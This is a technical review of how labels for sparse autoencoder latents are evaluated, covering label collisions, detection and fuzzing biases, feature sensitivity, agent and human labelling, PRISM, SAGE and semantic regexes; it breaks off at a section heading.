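If both latents for the letter L are labelled "starts with L", a reader can't tell them apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often different latents share a label. McCann used labels that people had written for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a project by Marks, Rager and colleagues on how groups of latents produce a model's behaviour. The 722 labelled latents, from SAEs on Gemma 2 2b and Pythia 70M, had only 235 distinct labels. About 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

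McCann also expresses the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the candidates. Picking out one of N latents takes log₂ N bits. If nₐ latents have label a, the label leaves log₂ nₐ bits unresolved for each of them. On average, then, the labels supply

log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

For the 722 latents, the label supplies 6.65 of the 9.5 bits needed to identify one. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely candidates. The label "plural nouns", which 101 latents share, accounts for about a third of this shortfall, since (101/722) × log₂ 101 is 0.93 bits.

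The labelers often knew that their labels were incomplete. They added notes to 70 latents, and 39 of the notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". The notes on different latents labeled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific text, several languages and the object position in a sentence. So the labelers knew of differences between some of these latents that the label left out, and a slightly longer label would have separated them.

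The figures overstate how often labels collide within one SAE, because McCann pools latents from different layers and models. Recording the model and layer along with the label would be enough to distinguish a latent in one layer of Gemma from one in Pythia. According to the paper's text, the "plural nouns" latents are in 18 layers, but the count in its table is of combinations of a layer and a component, such as the MLP or the attention output. If each combination has one SAE, there are on average 5.6 "plural nouns" latents in each. A reader who knows the SAE then needs at least 2.5 more bits on average to identify the latent, compared with 6.7 for a reader who doesn't. If the count doesn't separate the two models, there could be up to 36 SAEs, and the average could be as low as 2.8 latents per SAE.

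Ten latents called "she" come from a single combination of layer and component, as do nine called "he", so pooling layers can't explain these collisions. They are the clearest evidence that one dictionary can hold many latents with the same label, but they don't show that the latents came from a split. To show that, someone would have to find a single "she" latent in a smaller SAE and trace it forward to larger ones.

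The selection of latents also makes collisions more likely. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, and they cover 326 of the 722 latents. Researchers studying circuits have good reason to collect many latents that deal with the same grammatical problem. Labels supplied 61.8% of the bits needed for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia, and McCann attributes Gemma's worse result largely to this kind of concentration. A random sample from a whole dictionary would probably contain fewer latents with the same label, so 82% is a poor estimate for SAEs in general.

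The paper gives 470 latents for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746 and leaves 24 unaccounted for. Depending on the labels of those 24, between 79% and 86% of latents would be in a collision, so they can't change the overall result much.

McCann also tested no machine-written labels, which is a bigger gap. He expects these to repeat across features even more often than human labels, because explainer models write short, general phrases. It is plausible that their meanings would repeat more often, but counting identical strings might not show it, since one label might be "plural nouns" and the next "nouns in plural form". The human labels already have this problem, as "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels.

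### Testing a label against similar latents

McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label can tell its latent from similar ones.

1. Record where each latent fires in a sample of text, and choose the k latents whose firing overlaps most with that of the latent under test. The overlap is the number of places where both fire divided by the number where at least one does.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw several pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates only the latent under test and the other activates only the neighbour.
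3. Give the judge the label and ask how likely the latent is to fire on each text.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates the latent under test.

For the lower-case latent, a pair might contain "lamp" and "London". The label "starts with L" fits both words, so the judge can only guess, and the score should be about 0.5. With the label "starts with a lower-case l", the judge should nearly always choose "lamp". McCann's formula gives no credit for a tie, though, so a judge that assigned both words exactly the same probability would produce a score of 0. Counting each tie as half a point would fix this.

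McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, and estimates that this would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score. He did not run the test on any latents, so how well it works is unknown. A cheaper proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, however accurate the label was for each latent. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by varying its wording.

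Choosing neighbours by how often they fire together may miss latents produced by the same split. The two latents for "L" never fire on the same token, so if the researcher counts overlap by token, neither would appear among the other's neighbours. Counting by passage would help, since many passages contain both kinds of "L". McCann also mentions choosing neighbours by the similarity of their decoder directions, which should work better after a clean split because the new latents still point in much the same direction.

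## How label scores treat latents that are hard to describe

McCann's discrimination score addresses a weakness in detection and fuzzing. Both tests need cases where the latent stays off, and the usual pipelines choose those cases at random. Random text seldom matches the label, so it rarely shows that a label is too broad.

### Why random passages favour broad labels

The earlier example of a latent that fires on birds but not owls can be extended with invented numbers. In this version, a corpus has a million short passages, and 1,000 of them each mention one kind of bird. The latent fires on 600 of these but not on the other 400, which mention owls, ducks or chickens, because more specific latents have absorbed those cases. Another 9,000 passages mention other animals.

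Paulo and colleagues compared labelling methods by testing each label on 100 passages where the latent fires and 100 where it doesn't. If the non-firing passages are random, about 96% of such tests contain no passages about owls, ducks or chickens. The table shows the expected scores for a judge that applies every label correctly. In the last column, passages about owls, ducks or chickens replace 50 of the 100 random ones.

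| Label | Label recall | Label precision | Detection, random passages | Detection, half about owls, ducks or chickens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "birds" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| "animals" | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.995 | 0.748 |
| "songbirds" | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| "birds except owls, ducks and chickens" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When half the test passages are ones the latent fires on and the rest are random, "animals" scores far better than "songbirds", although the latent fires on every passage about songbirds and on only 6% of those about animals. A label that is too narrow gets firing passages wrong, but the random passages almost never include the ones that an overly broad label would get wrong. Anyone who picks labels by this score will therefore tend to pick broad ones.

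EleutherAI acknowledged this bias when it introduced detection and fuzzing, and expected it to get worse as larger SAEs learn more specific latents. Researchers still use random passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in label scores to choices in the pipeline, and it scored detection with ten random negative sentences per latent. In the bird example, only about one in 250 such tests would mention an owl, a duck or a chicken.

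Fuzzing doesn't solve the problem. Its wrong examples are usually passages that activate the latent, but with the wrong tokens marked, such as "the" in a sentence about a sparrow, so they can't be used to show that the latent stays off on owls.

The bias also complicates some advice about writing labels. Labels based on the whole range of activation score better on average than labels based on the strongest activations, but Paulo and colleagues found them worse for identifying passages where the latent does not fire. The test barely penalises labels that are too broad, so part of the whole-range labels' higher average score may come from the scoring method. Paulo and colleagues say that the selection of non-activating examples needs more work.

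*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often labels are too broad. In an informal check, language models turned some of the paper's labels into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a program can run over any amount of text. About half of these labels were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check probably suits labels about words and spelling better than labels about topics.

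A judge can sometimes score well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random latents in GPT-2 small. Each run has twenty activating examples of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token, and five non-activating examples with marks in other places. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

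These judges evidently didn't exploit the shortcut fully, or they would have scored higher. Still, if a rule can pass a test without using the label, passing is poor evidence for the label. Cutting the passages at random offsets removes the shortcut. In a simulation test on such passages, activations predicted from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations, compared with 0.013 for shuffled labels. So the labels carry information, but fuzzing scores from the original layout can't measure how much.

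### Negatives that resemble the firing passages

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, replace random negatives with close ones found by sentence similarity. For a latent labelled "birds", these might include sentences about owls on which the latent is off. They report that close negatives falsify labels more effectively and that the new evaluation exposes biases in existing methods. They also propose a structured format for labels.

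Such a change can reverse a ranking, as the last column of the bird table shows. "Birds" falls from 1.000 to 0.750, below "songbirds", while the correct label stays at 1.000. But the new score depends heavily on how many close negatives the test includes. If all 100 non-firing passages were about owls, ducks or chickens, "birds" would score 0.5, the same as guessing, even though it is a useful description of the latent. Its precision in the corpus is 0.60 whichever passages the test uses. A score from close negatives is therefore good for comparing two labels on the same passages, but it needs reweighting before it can be used to estimate how often a label is wrong in ordinary text.

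Choosing the negatives also requires some idea of which kind of similarity matters. EleutherAI tried using passages that activate latents with similar decoder directions as negatives. This could work well for absorption, because the absorbing latent's decoder includes part of the general latent's direction. But that part was small for "short", so the absorbing latent might not rank among the nearest neighbours. EleutherAI put the results of this method in an appendix because it didn't properly account for latents that fire together.

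No way of selecting test examples from a corpus will expose a label's mistake if the corpus contains no counterexample. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the hypothetical example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and a corpus where "Tom" always follows "Hello". The explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the label, and the label will still get a perfect score. To find the mistake, someone has to write a sentence in which "Tom" doesn't follow "Hello".

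Several methods test a label by writing new text and checking whether it activates the latent. *SAGE* (2025) describes a language model agent that can run its own experiments on a latent. One latent in Qwen3-4b had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent wrote sentences with "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". In another test, by He and colleagues, a latent that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions didn't activate on text written to fit that description, but did activate on text about the programming language Dart. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to more abstract latents. It tests supposed reasoning latents by injecting tokens into text and having a language model construct counterexamples.

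Generating text from a label and checking whether it activates the latent mainly tests the label's precision. If the label is "'stop' after 'don't'", all the generated sentences may activate the latent, and the test would miss that the latent also fires on "stop" after "won't". When the sentences don't activate the latent, the reason can be unclear. EleutherAI generated ten sentences for each of 300 labels and found that a significant fraction of the labels didn't produce activating text. Those labels might have omitted a necessary condition, the language model might have written poor examples, or the latents might be unreliable.

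### Feature sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolate that last possibility in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the label. They measure a latent's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that it fires on text similar to its activating examples.

1. They collect 15 passages on which the latent fires, ten from its strongest activations and five from a sample weighted by activation strength. Each passage includes ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
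2. They show these passages, with the activating tokens marked, to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new ones. The instructions tell it to keep what the examples share and to vary only what they vary.
3. They run the new passages through the model and its SAE. The sensitivity is the share of the passages on which the latent fires.

In early trials, also giving the generator an automatic label made the new text less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general. This is further evidence of overly broad labels, and it doesn't depend on a judge.

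Their most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million latents on the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2b. Most latents had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to fire on at least half of the text that resembled their examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Sampling error can't account for this. If each latent really fired on 90% of similar text, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less by chance.

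The 6% figure from Tian and colleagues doesn't support Parkhamchuk and Payne, who cite this work as showing that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues first removed any latent that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens or often failed to fire on shortened versions of its own examples. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents passed this filter. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the shortened-text filter and 0.98 after it. The removed latents were less reliable on short passages, though some may just need a longer context.

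People also found the generated text convincing. Annotators compared new passages with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. This is good evidence that the failures come from the latent rather than the generated text when the latent follows a meaning that readers can recognise. The evidence is weaker when the latent follows a spelling pattern, because the generator and the annotators could both miss it.

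Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the average fell from 0.92–0.94 at about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at about a million. The trend held after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire, and appeared in all seven designs they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. Label scores usually rise as SAEs get wider, so they can improve while latents fail to fire on more of the text they seem to describe. At a fixed width, sensitivity rose with L0.

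Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, but their test may miss much of it. The bird latent's examples mention sparrows and gulls but never owls. A generator that follows the instruction not to introduce new kinds of variation will also write about sparrows and gulls, and the latent will score 1.0. If the generator instead wrote about birds in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, the latent would score 0.6. A low score is therefore a strong warning, but a latent with a high score can still have large gaps.

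### Experts, an agent and the standard pipeline

Better evidence should lead to better labels, and Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether it also leads to better scores. They began with 50 labels from Delphi, the standard pipeline, including the "short substrings" label for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u". The latents came from an SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2b. The two researchers checked whether each label

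- accounts for most of the latent's activations;
- takes one or two brief sentences;
- holds up on edge cases and weak activations;
- has clear boundaries;
- mentions any clear effect on the output.

Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input for latents that mainly concerned the output. Two were factually wrong. The other three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges for a latent about the timing of formal events. The failure rate depends on what the researchers chose to require, since a label that omits the output may still predict perfectly where the latent fires.

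They then built an agent to avoid these faults. It could examine passages at different activation levels, look at the tokens a latent promotes, write sentences to test a hypothesis, and strengthen the latent while the model generated text. In targeted runs on latents where Delphi had failed, the agent sometimes did clearly better. For example, Delphi labeled one latent as the preposition "on", while the agent correctly labeled it as television-related nouns.

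Human interpretability experts also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia, testing their own prompts and steering the model. For 27 latents, the labels from all three methods had detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The embedding score uses a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, and checks whether the label's list is closer to those of passages where the latent fires than to those of passages where it doesn't.

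| Measure | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Latents on which the method scored best | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The post's summary compares 58% for the humans with 82% and 84% for the other two, but 58% is only the humans' detection score. Their average is 67.6%, which is still much lower. The agent did no better than the simpler pipeline, although it cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, compared with a fraction of a cent for the labels of Paulo and colleagues.

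The scores influenced how the agent worked. On one latent, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then rephrased its label 45 times to gain two percentage points. It seldom used its steering tool, because describing the output doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's, and the two methods' scores correlated at 0.81. By contrast, the successful cases in *SAGE* concern whether a label holds up in new experiments, where an agent should have an advantage.

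### Is the limit in the latents or in the judge?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the highest score a label can reach depends on the latent. On this view, absorption, splitting and polysemanticity leave many latents without a clean one-sentence description, so further investigation can't help. To support this, they group the latents by token concentration, the share of a latent's total activation that falls on its most common token. The "best" column uses each latent's highest score from the three methods.

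| Token concentration | Latents | Best | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0.5 or more) | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| Moderate (0.2 to 0.5) | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| Broad (0.1 to 0.2) | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Diffuse (below 0.1) | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The best scores fall as activation spreads over more tokens. This is consistent with a ceiling on scores, but also with single-token latents being easier to judge. A judge can check for the phrase "so far" at a glance, but has to interpret a passage to decide whether it is sarcastic, even if the label is exactly right. The best of three attempts is also not the highest possible score. The researchers wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result, and it beat both Delphi and the agent, although it may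 have gained more from exploiting the test than from describing latents better.

The experts' labels scored lower than the automated labels on the same latents. On the five narrow latents, the experts' labels averaged 70% and the automated labels averaged about 90%. A ceiling can't explain that gap, so something about the labels or the judge must.

The "so far" latent is the clearest case. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label scored 59%, and it covered "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date". If the latent fires on half of the test passages, the judge must have recognised at least 95% of those from Delphi's label to reach 97.5%, so nearly all of them presumably contained "so far". The human label also covers that phrase, so a judge that applied it literally should have recognised the same passages. It might have made a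 few extra mistakes where "thus far" or "to date" appeared and the latent was off, but those phrases are far too rare in random text to lower the score by 38 percentage points.

The judge therefore seems to have applied the longer label badly. A program that searched for the three phrases could confirm this. Human labels came within two points of the others on embedding scoring, which doesn't need a language model to answer yes or no. This is limited support, because embedding scores agree only weakly with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.32 in tests by Paulo and colleagues). The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges give lower scores.

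Some of the human labels may have been poor. One described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. The researchers say it was accurate in manual testing. But a judge that could not use the label should have scored about 50% on a balanced test, so much lower scores suggest that the label misled the judge. A judge that kept answering "no" could also score this low if the test had more firing than non-firing passages. With EleutherAI's early mix of 50 firing and 20 non-firing passages, a judge that always answered "no" would score 29%.

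Earlier comparisons give little reason to expect human labels to be so much worse. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama and Claude scored about as well as a human's. EleutherAI's human labels came from one researcher who described 35 latents, and EleutherAI warned at the time that people don't always write labels with these scores in mind. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote their labels to satisfy the five criteria. They tried to cover weak activations, which are noisier than the strongest ones and make up more than 98% of the total. To do this, they had to add qualifications, which the judge then had to interpret.

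The judge best explains the "so far" result, and probably much of the human deficit. The latents may still limit the best achievable score in the diffuse group, but the experiment can't separate that from the difficulty of judging. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues more generally that label-based scores mix the quality of the label with the interpretability of the latent, and proposes tests that need no label. Parkhamchuk and Payne call their evidence for a ceiling weak. It comes from 27 latents in one layer of one model, and three of the four groups have only five latents each. They published it as a LessWrong post without peer review.

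### Which test can reveal which fault

A faulty label can score well on one test and badly on another. The table assumes a competent judge, and most of its examples come from latents introduced in earlier sections.

| What the latent fires on or does | Faulty label | Tests likely to miss the fault | Tests that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on citations, Korean and HTTP requests | "academic citations" | Sensitivity, or detection with only the strongest activations | Detection across all levels of activation |
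| Fires on "the" in mathematical prose | "the word 'the'" | Fuzzing | Detection |
| Fires on "the" in mathematical prose | "mathematical prose" | Detection with random passages | Fuzzing |
| Fires on the token "tasks" | "jobs and responsibilities" | Detection with random passages | Passages with synonyms such as "duties" |
| Fires on tokens that end in "u" | "short substrings" | Negatives on similar topics | A program that checks the label token by token |
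| Fires at positions 40 to 44 | "function words in narrative passages" | Any test on short excerpts | Comparing activations with position numbers |
| Changes the scores of next tokens that begin with "R" | "general prose" | Detection and fuzzing | Changing the latent and observing the output |
| Fires on birds but not owls | "birds" | Detection, fuzzing and often sensitivity | Passages about owls |
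| Fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" | "starts with L" | Fuzzing with randomly placed marks | Passages that activate the capital "L" latent |

The two labels for "the" in mathematical prose show why it helps to use detection and fuzzing together. The label "the word 'the'" passes fuzzing but fails detection because nearly every passage contains the word, as with the earlier label for linking verbs. The label "mathematical prose" passes detection because it identifies the right passages, but it fails fuzzing because it doesn't indicate which word should be marked.

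Sensitivity can help separate a bad label from a bad latent. If sensitivity is high and the label score is low, the latent fires reliably on text like its examples, and the problem is probably the label or the judge. Tian and colleagues inspected such latents and found that they generally looked interpretable. But a polysemantic latent can produce the same pattern, because a generator given examples of citations, Korean and HTTP requests can imitate all three. If the label score is high and sensitivity is low, the latent doesn't fire on some text like its examples, and a better description of its strongest passages won't change that. This check leaves out most positional latents, because a latent that fires only at position 40 won't fire on a 21-token excerpt, and the filter removes it.

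Tests that check only whether a latent fires ignore how strongly it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) created 80 artificial latents with high, middle and zero activation levels, and compared each latent's correct label with one that swapped the high and middle levels. Both labels identify the same active passages. The paper measured how often each method gave the correct label the higher score, counting a tie as half. A method called DAME did best, leading binary detection by 0.42 and the paper's version of fuzzing by 0.76. Since the maximum is 1, binary detection reached at most 0.58, where 0.5 means that neither label scored higher more often. Fuzzing reached at most 0.24, so it gave the swapped label the higher score more often than the correct one. When a latent fires strongly on one concept and weakly on another, a good detection score therefore doesn't establish that the label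 matches each concept to the right level.

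## Descriptions with several parts

The description of a latent that fires on citations, Korean and HTTP requests needs three parts, and the description of a latent that fires on "the" in mathematical prose needs two. Adding an alternative, such as "or Korean", widens a description and can raise its label recall, while adding a condition, such as "in mathematical prose", narrows it and can raise its precision. PRISM adds alternatives, the *SAGE* agent can add both, and semantic regexes are a notation for writing either.

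### One label for each cluster

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) group the passages that activate a neuron or SAE latent before labelling them, so that each group can have its own label.

1. They run the model on web text in excerpts of 512 tokens and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. They then take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of these averages.
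2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, uses these to divide the excerpts into five clusters.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short label.
4. The embedding model converts the five labels into lists of numbers too. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs of labels, so a low score means that the labels differ and the unit is probably polysemantic.

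The 20 strongest excerpts overall might all concern one concept, as with the latent for buffers and Buffy. Taking 1,000 excerpts instead makes a second concept more likely to appear.

Clustering can also make one concept look like several. It compares whole excerpts, so it probably sorts them mainly by subject, even when the unit responds to a single word or a few letters. One latent in GPT-2 small received the label "A person's name containing 'ib'" for one cluster and "International Business Machines (a technology company) and cystic fibrosis" for another. "IBM" and "fibrosis" both contain "ib", so the latent probably responds to that spelling, which one short label would cover. But the two labels have little meaning in common, which pushes the score towards "polysemantic". The instructions to Gemini make this mistake more likely because they require overarching concepts and forbid quoting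 words from the excerpts.

### The advantage of five attempts

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts to fit it and compared the unit's average activation on these with its average on 1,000 random texts. The AUC is the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more than a random text does, so an uninformative label should score about 0.5. They compared PRISM with several single-label methods, including those of Bills and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Neuronpedia and the research lab Transluce. Each column of the table covers 60 units, except the GPT-2 small column, which covers 59.

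| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8b neurons | GPT-2 small latents | Gemma 2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best single-label method | 0.64 (Bills and colleagues) | 0.59 (Transluce) | 0.57 (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | 0.62 (Neuronpedia) |

Comparing 0.85 with 0.64 is misleading because PRISM's score is for the best of five labels per neuron, while the other method produces only one. The average PRISM label scored 0.65, about the same as a label from Bills and colleagues. Picking the best of five raises the score even when the labels are wrong. When Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The best of the five real labels scored 0.20 higher, so PRISM's labels do reflect something about these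 neurons.

PRISM scored 0.75 on the same neurons with only one cluster, and therefore one label, so about half of its lead over the method of Bills and colleagues must come from differences other than the number of labels, such as the choice of passages or the explainer model. Adding clusters raised the best label's score but lowered the average. Kopf and colleagues attribute the drop to coherent patterns being split between clusters.

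The size of PRISM's lead also depends on which model writes the test texts. Gemini wrote both the labels and the texts in the main experiment, and may interpret its own labels more easily than other models do. PRISM's best label scored 0.58 against 0.54 for the label from Bills and colleagues when Qwen3 32B wrote the texts, 0.61 against 0.56 when Phi-4 did, and 0.71 against 0.60 when DeepSeek R1 did. The ranking stayed the same, as Kopf and colleagues point out, but the lead shrank from 0.21 to between 0.04 and 0.11.

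For SAE latents, PRISM's best label tied with the best single-label method on GPT-2 small and did worse than Neuronpedia's label on Gemma. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than latents, and take this as further reason to doubt that SAEs improve interpretability.

A score near 0.5 means something different for a latent, though, because a latent may stay off on both the written and the random texts. Such ties should give a score of about 0.5 if each counts as half a point. The published formula gives ties no credit, but the averages would then be much lower for latents that rarely fire. On GPT-2 small, even the texts written for the best of the five labels activated only 17 of the 59 latents more strongly on average than the random texts did. Many of the scores near 0.5 therefore probably come from latents that the written texts failed to activate,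 which can happen even when the label is accurate.

The first step of PRISM may also suit neurons better than latents. If a latent fires on only 0.2% of excerpts, about 800 of the 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% do not activate it, so k-means would cluster mostly irrelevant text. The explainer receives only excerpts with positive activations, which limits the damage, but some clusters may contain few or none. Kopf and colleagues checked how far activation falls across the top 1%, but only for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

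### What five labels leave untested

PRISM is mainly meant to cover everything a unit responds to, but its description score tests each label separately. For the latent that fires on citations, Korean and HTTP requests, the label "academic citations" alone should have an AUC close to 1, because texts with citations would activate the latent far more often than random texts. A single-label method that missed Korean and HTTP requests would therefore score as well as PRISM. To show that extra labels help, one would have to collect new activating passages and measure what fraction fit at least one of the five labels, which is the label recall of the whole description.

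Always using five clusters causes problems when a latent has fewer or more than five concepts. A latent for one concept still gets five labels, and someone has to notice that they mean much the same thing. For one Gemma latent, nearly every label mentioned units of time. A latent with seven unrelated concepts can't get a separate label for each, and a concept that appears in only 20 of the 1,000 excerpts may be grouped into a larger cluster. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters can't guarantee that the labels include all of a unit's concepts, or even the most important ones.

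They also had people label the clusters and rate how similar they were. In an early version of the paper, one co-author did this for six units without seeing Gemini's labels. In the later version, seven outside participants did it instead, for eight units, rating the similarity of each pair of clusters from 0 to 1. Their ratings mostly followed the polysemanticity score. For example, a GPT-2 small latent with a score of 0.30 had an average human rating of 0.40, and two Gemma latents with high scores were rated 0.90 and 0.80.

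This is much better evidence than one co-author's judgement, but eight units is still a small sample. The participants also worked from PRISM's clusters, so their ratings support using embeddings to compare labels but don't show whether the clusters match distinctions that affect the unit's activation. A person who reads 20 excerpts about IBM and then 20 about cystic fibrosis may well write two different labels, as Gemini did.

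PRISM is also slow. It took about nine minutes per unit on one data-centre GPU, so an SAE with 16,000 latents would need about 100 days on the same hardware.

### Hypotheses that have to survive a test

*SAGE* starts with several hypotheses about a latent instead of several clusters. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that most activate the latent and proposes four explanations, at least one of which concerns text that should not activate it. For each explanation, it writes a test sentence and runs the sentence through the model and its SAE. It then does one of four things:

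- accept the explanation, if the sentence activated the latent strongly, as predicted;
- reject it, if repeated tests have failed;
- refine it, if the result was a partial match;
- keep it and try a different sentence, if the result contradicted the prediction. *SAGE* calls this "refute", although the explanation survives.

When every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the agent runs out of turns, a final step combines the accepted ones into a description. Two accepted explanations that don't overlap suggest a polysemantic latent. The number of parts therefore depends on the tests, whereas PRISM fixes it in advance.

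The descriptions can be more precise about spelling than ordinary labels. *SAGE* found that one Gemma latent fires on fragments ending in "m", most strongly after certain vowels. The descriptions can also include exclusions. Neuronpedia's label for another latent mentioned synchronisation and locks in multithreaded code. *SAGE* added that the latent doesn't respond to "lock" in ordinary prose, after testing a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door.

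The evaluation used two measures on ten latents from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the description that activate the latent at more than half of its highest known activation. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on passages that the explainer hasn't seen. The table shows the published results averaged over the four layers.

| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, *SAGE* | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, *SAGE* |
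|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, but the test is similar to what the agent does on its turns, which is to write sentences from an explanation and check whether they activate the latent. Predictive accuracy is a more independent test, and it improved modestly, with almost no gain on Qwen3-4b.

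A complete description can score lower on generative accuracy than a partial one. Suppose a latent fires at 10 on citations and at 4 on Korean text. The label "academic citations" could score 1.0. "Academic citations or Korean" describes the latent more accurately, but if half the sentences generated from it are in Korean, that half falls below the threshold of 5 and the score drops to 0.5.

Most of *SAGE*'s advantage probably comes from testing explanations rather than from starting with many. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five initial explanations, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. With so few latents per layer, differences this small could easily be noise. The paper suggests that the later explanations are often redundant. It names ten as the default here but gives four in its main set-up.

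Ma and colleagues, who introduced the close negatives, also divide each explanation into components and revise it over several rounds with a tree-based explainer. They report that both the component structure and the tree-based explainer improve the explanations.

### A language for labels

A multi-part description in ordinary prose can be ambiguous. In "plural nouns or verbs in algebra texts", it is unclear whether the nouns also have to be in algebra texts. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a small formal language that removes this kind of ambiguity. They surveyed thousands of latents on Neuronpedia and added components until the language could describe every latent they examined.

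The basic components say what kind of match the latent requires:

- A symbol is an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches "color".
- A lexeme is a word in any of its forms. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field is a category of meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

A description can combine several components. A sequence requires one component to follow another, so `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a politician's surname after a title. A context restricts a match to a certain kind of text, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes a component optional.

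Three latents from earlier sections look like this in the language:

- The latent that fires on the token "tasks" becomes `[:symbol tasks:]`.
- The latent for "the" in mathematical prose becomes `@{:context mathematics:}([:symbol the:])`.
- A latent that fires on both citations and Korean becomes `[:field academic citation:]|[:field Korean word:]`.

The first translation shows the main advantage of the language. The latent's prose label also wrongly covered "duties". In a semantic regex, the explainer has to choose a symbol, a lexeme or a field, and each leads to a different prediction about "task" and "duties". The explainer can still choose wrongly, but the mistake is easier to find.

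Some latents remain awkward to describe. The language has no operator for "except", so it can't directly express "birds except owls". It also has no component for position in the text, the last letter of a token or an effect on the output. An explainer could write `[:field tokens ending in u:]`, but that is a prose label inside brackets. A semantic regex, unlike an ordinary regular expression, also usually needs a language model to decide what matches, because there is no complete list of what counts as a field or a context.

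### Accuracy, length and consistency

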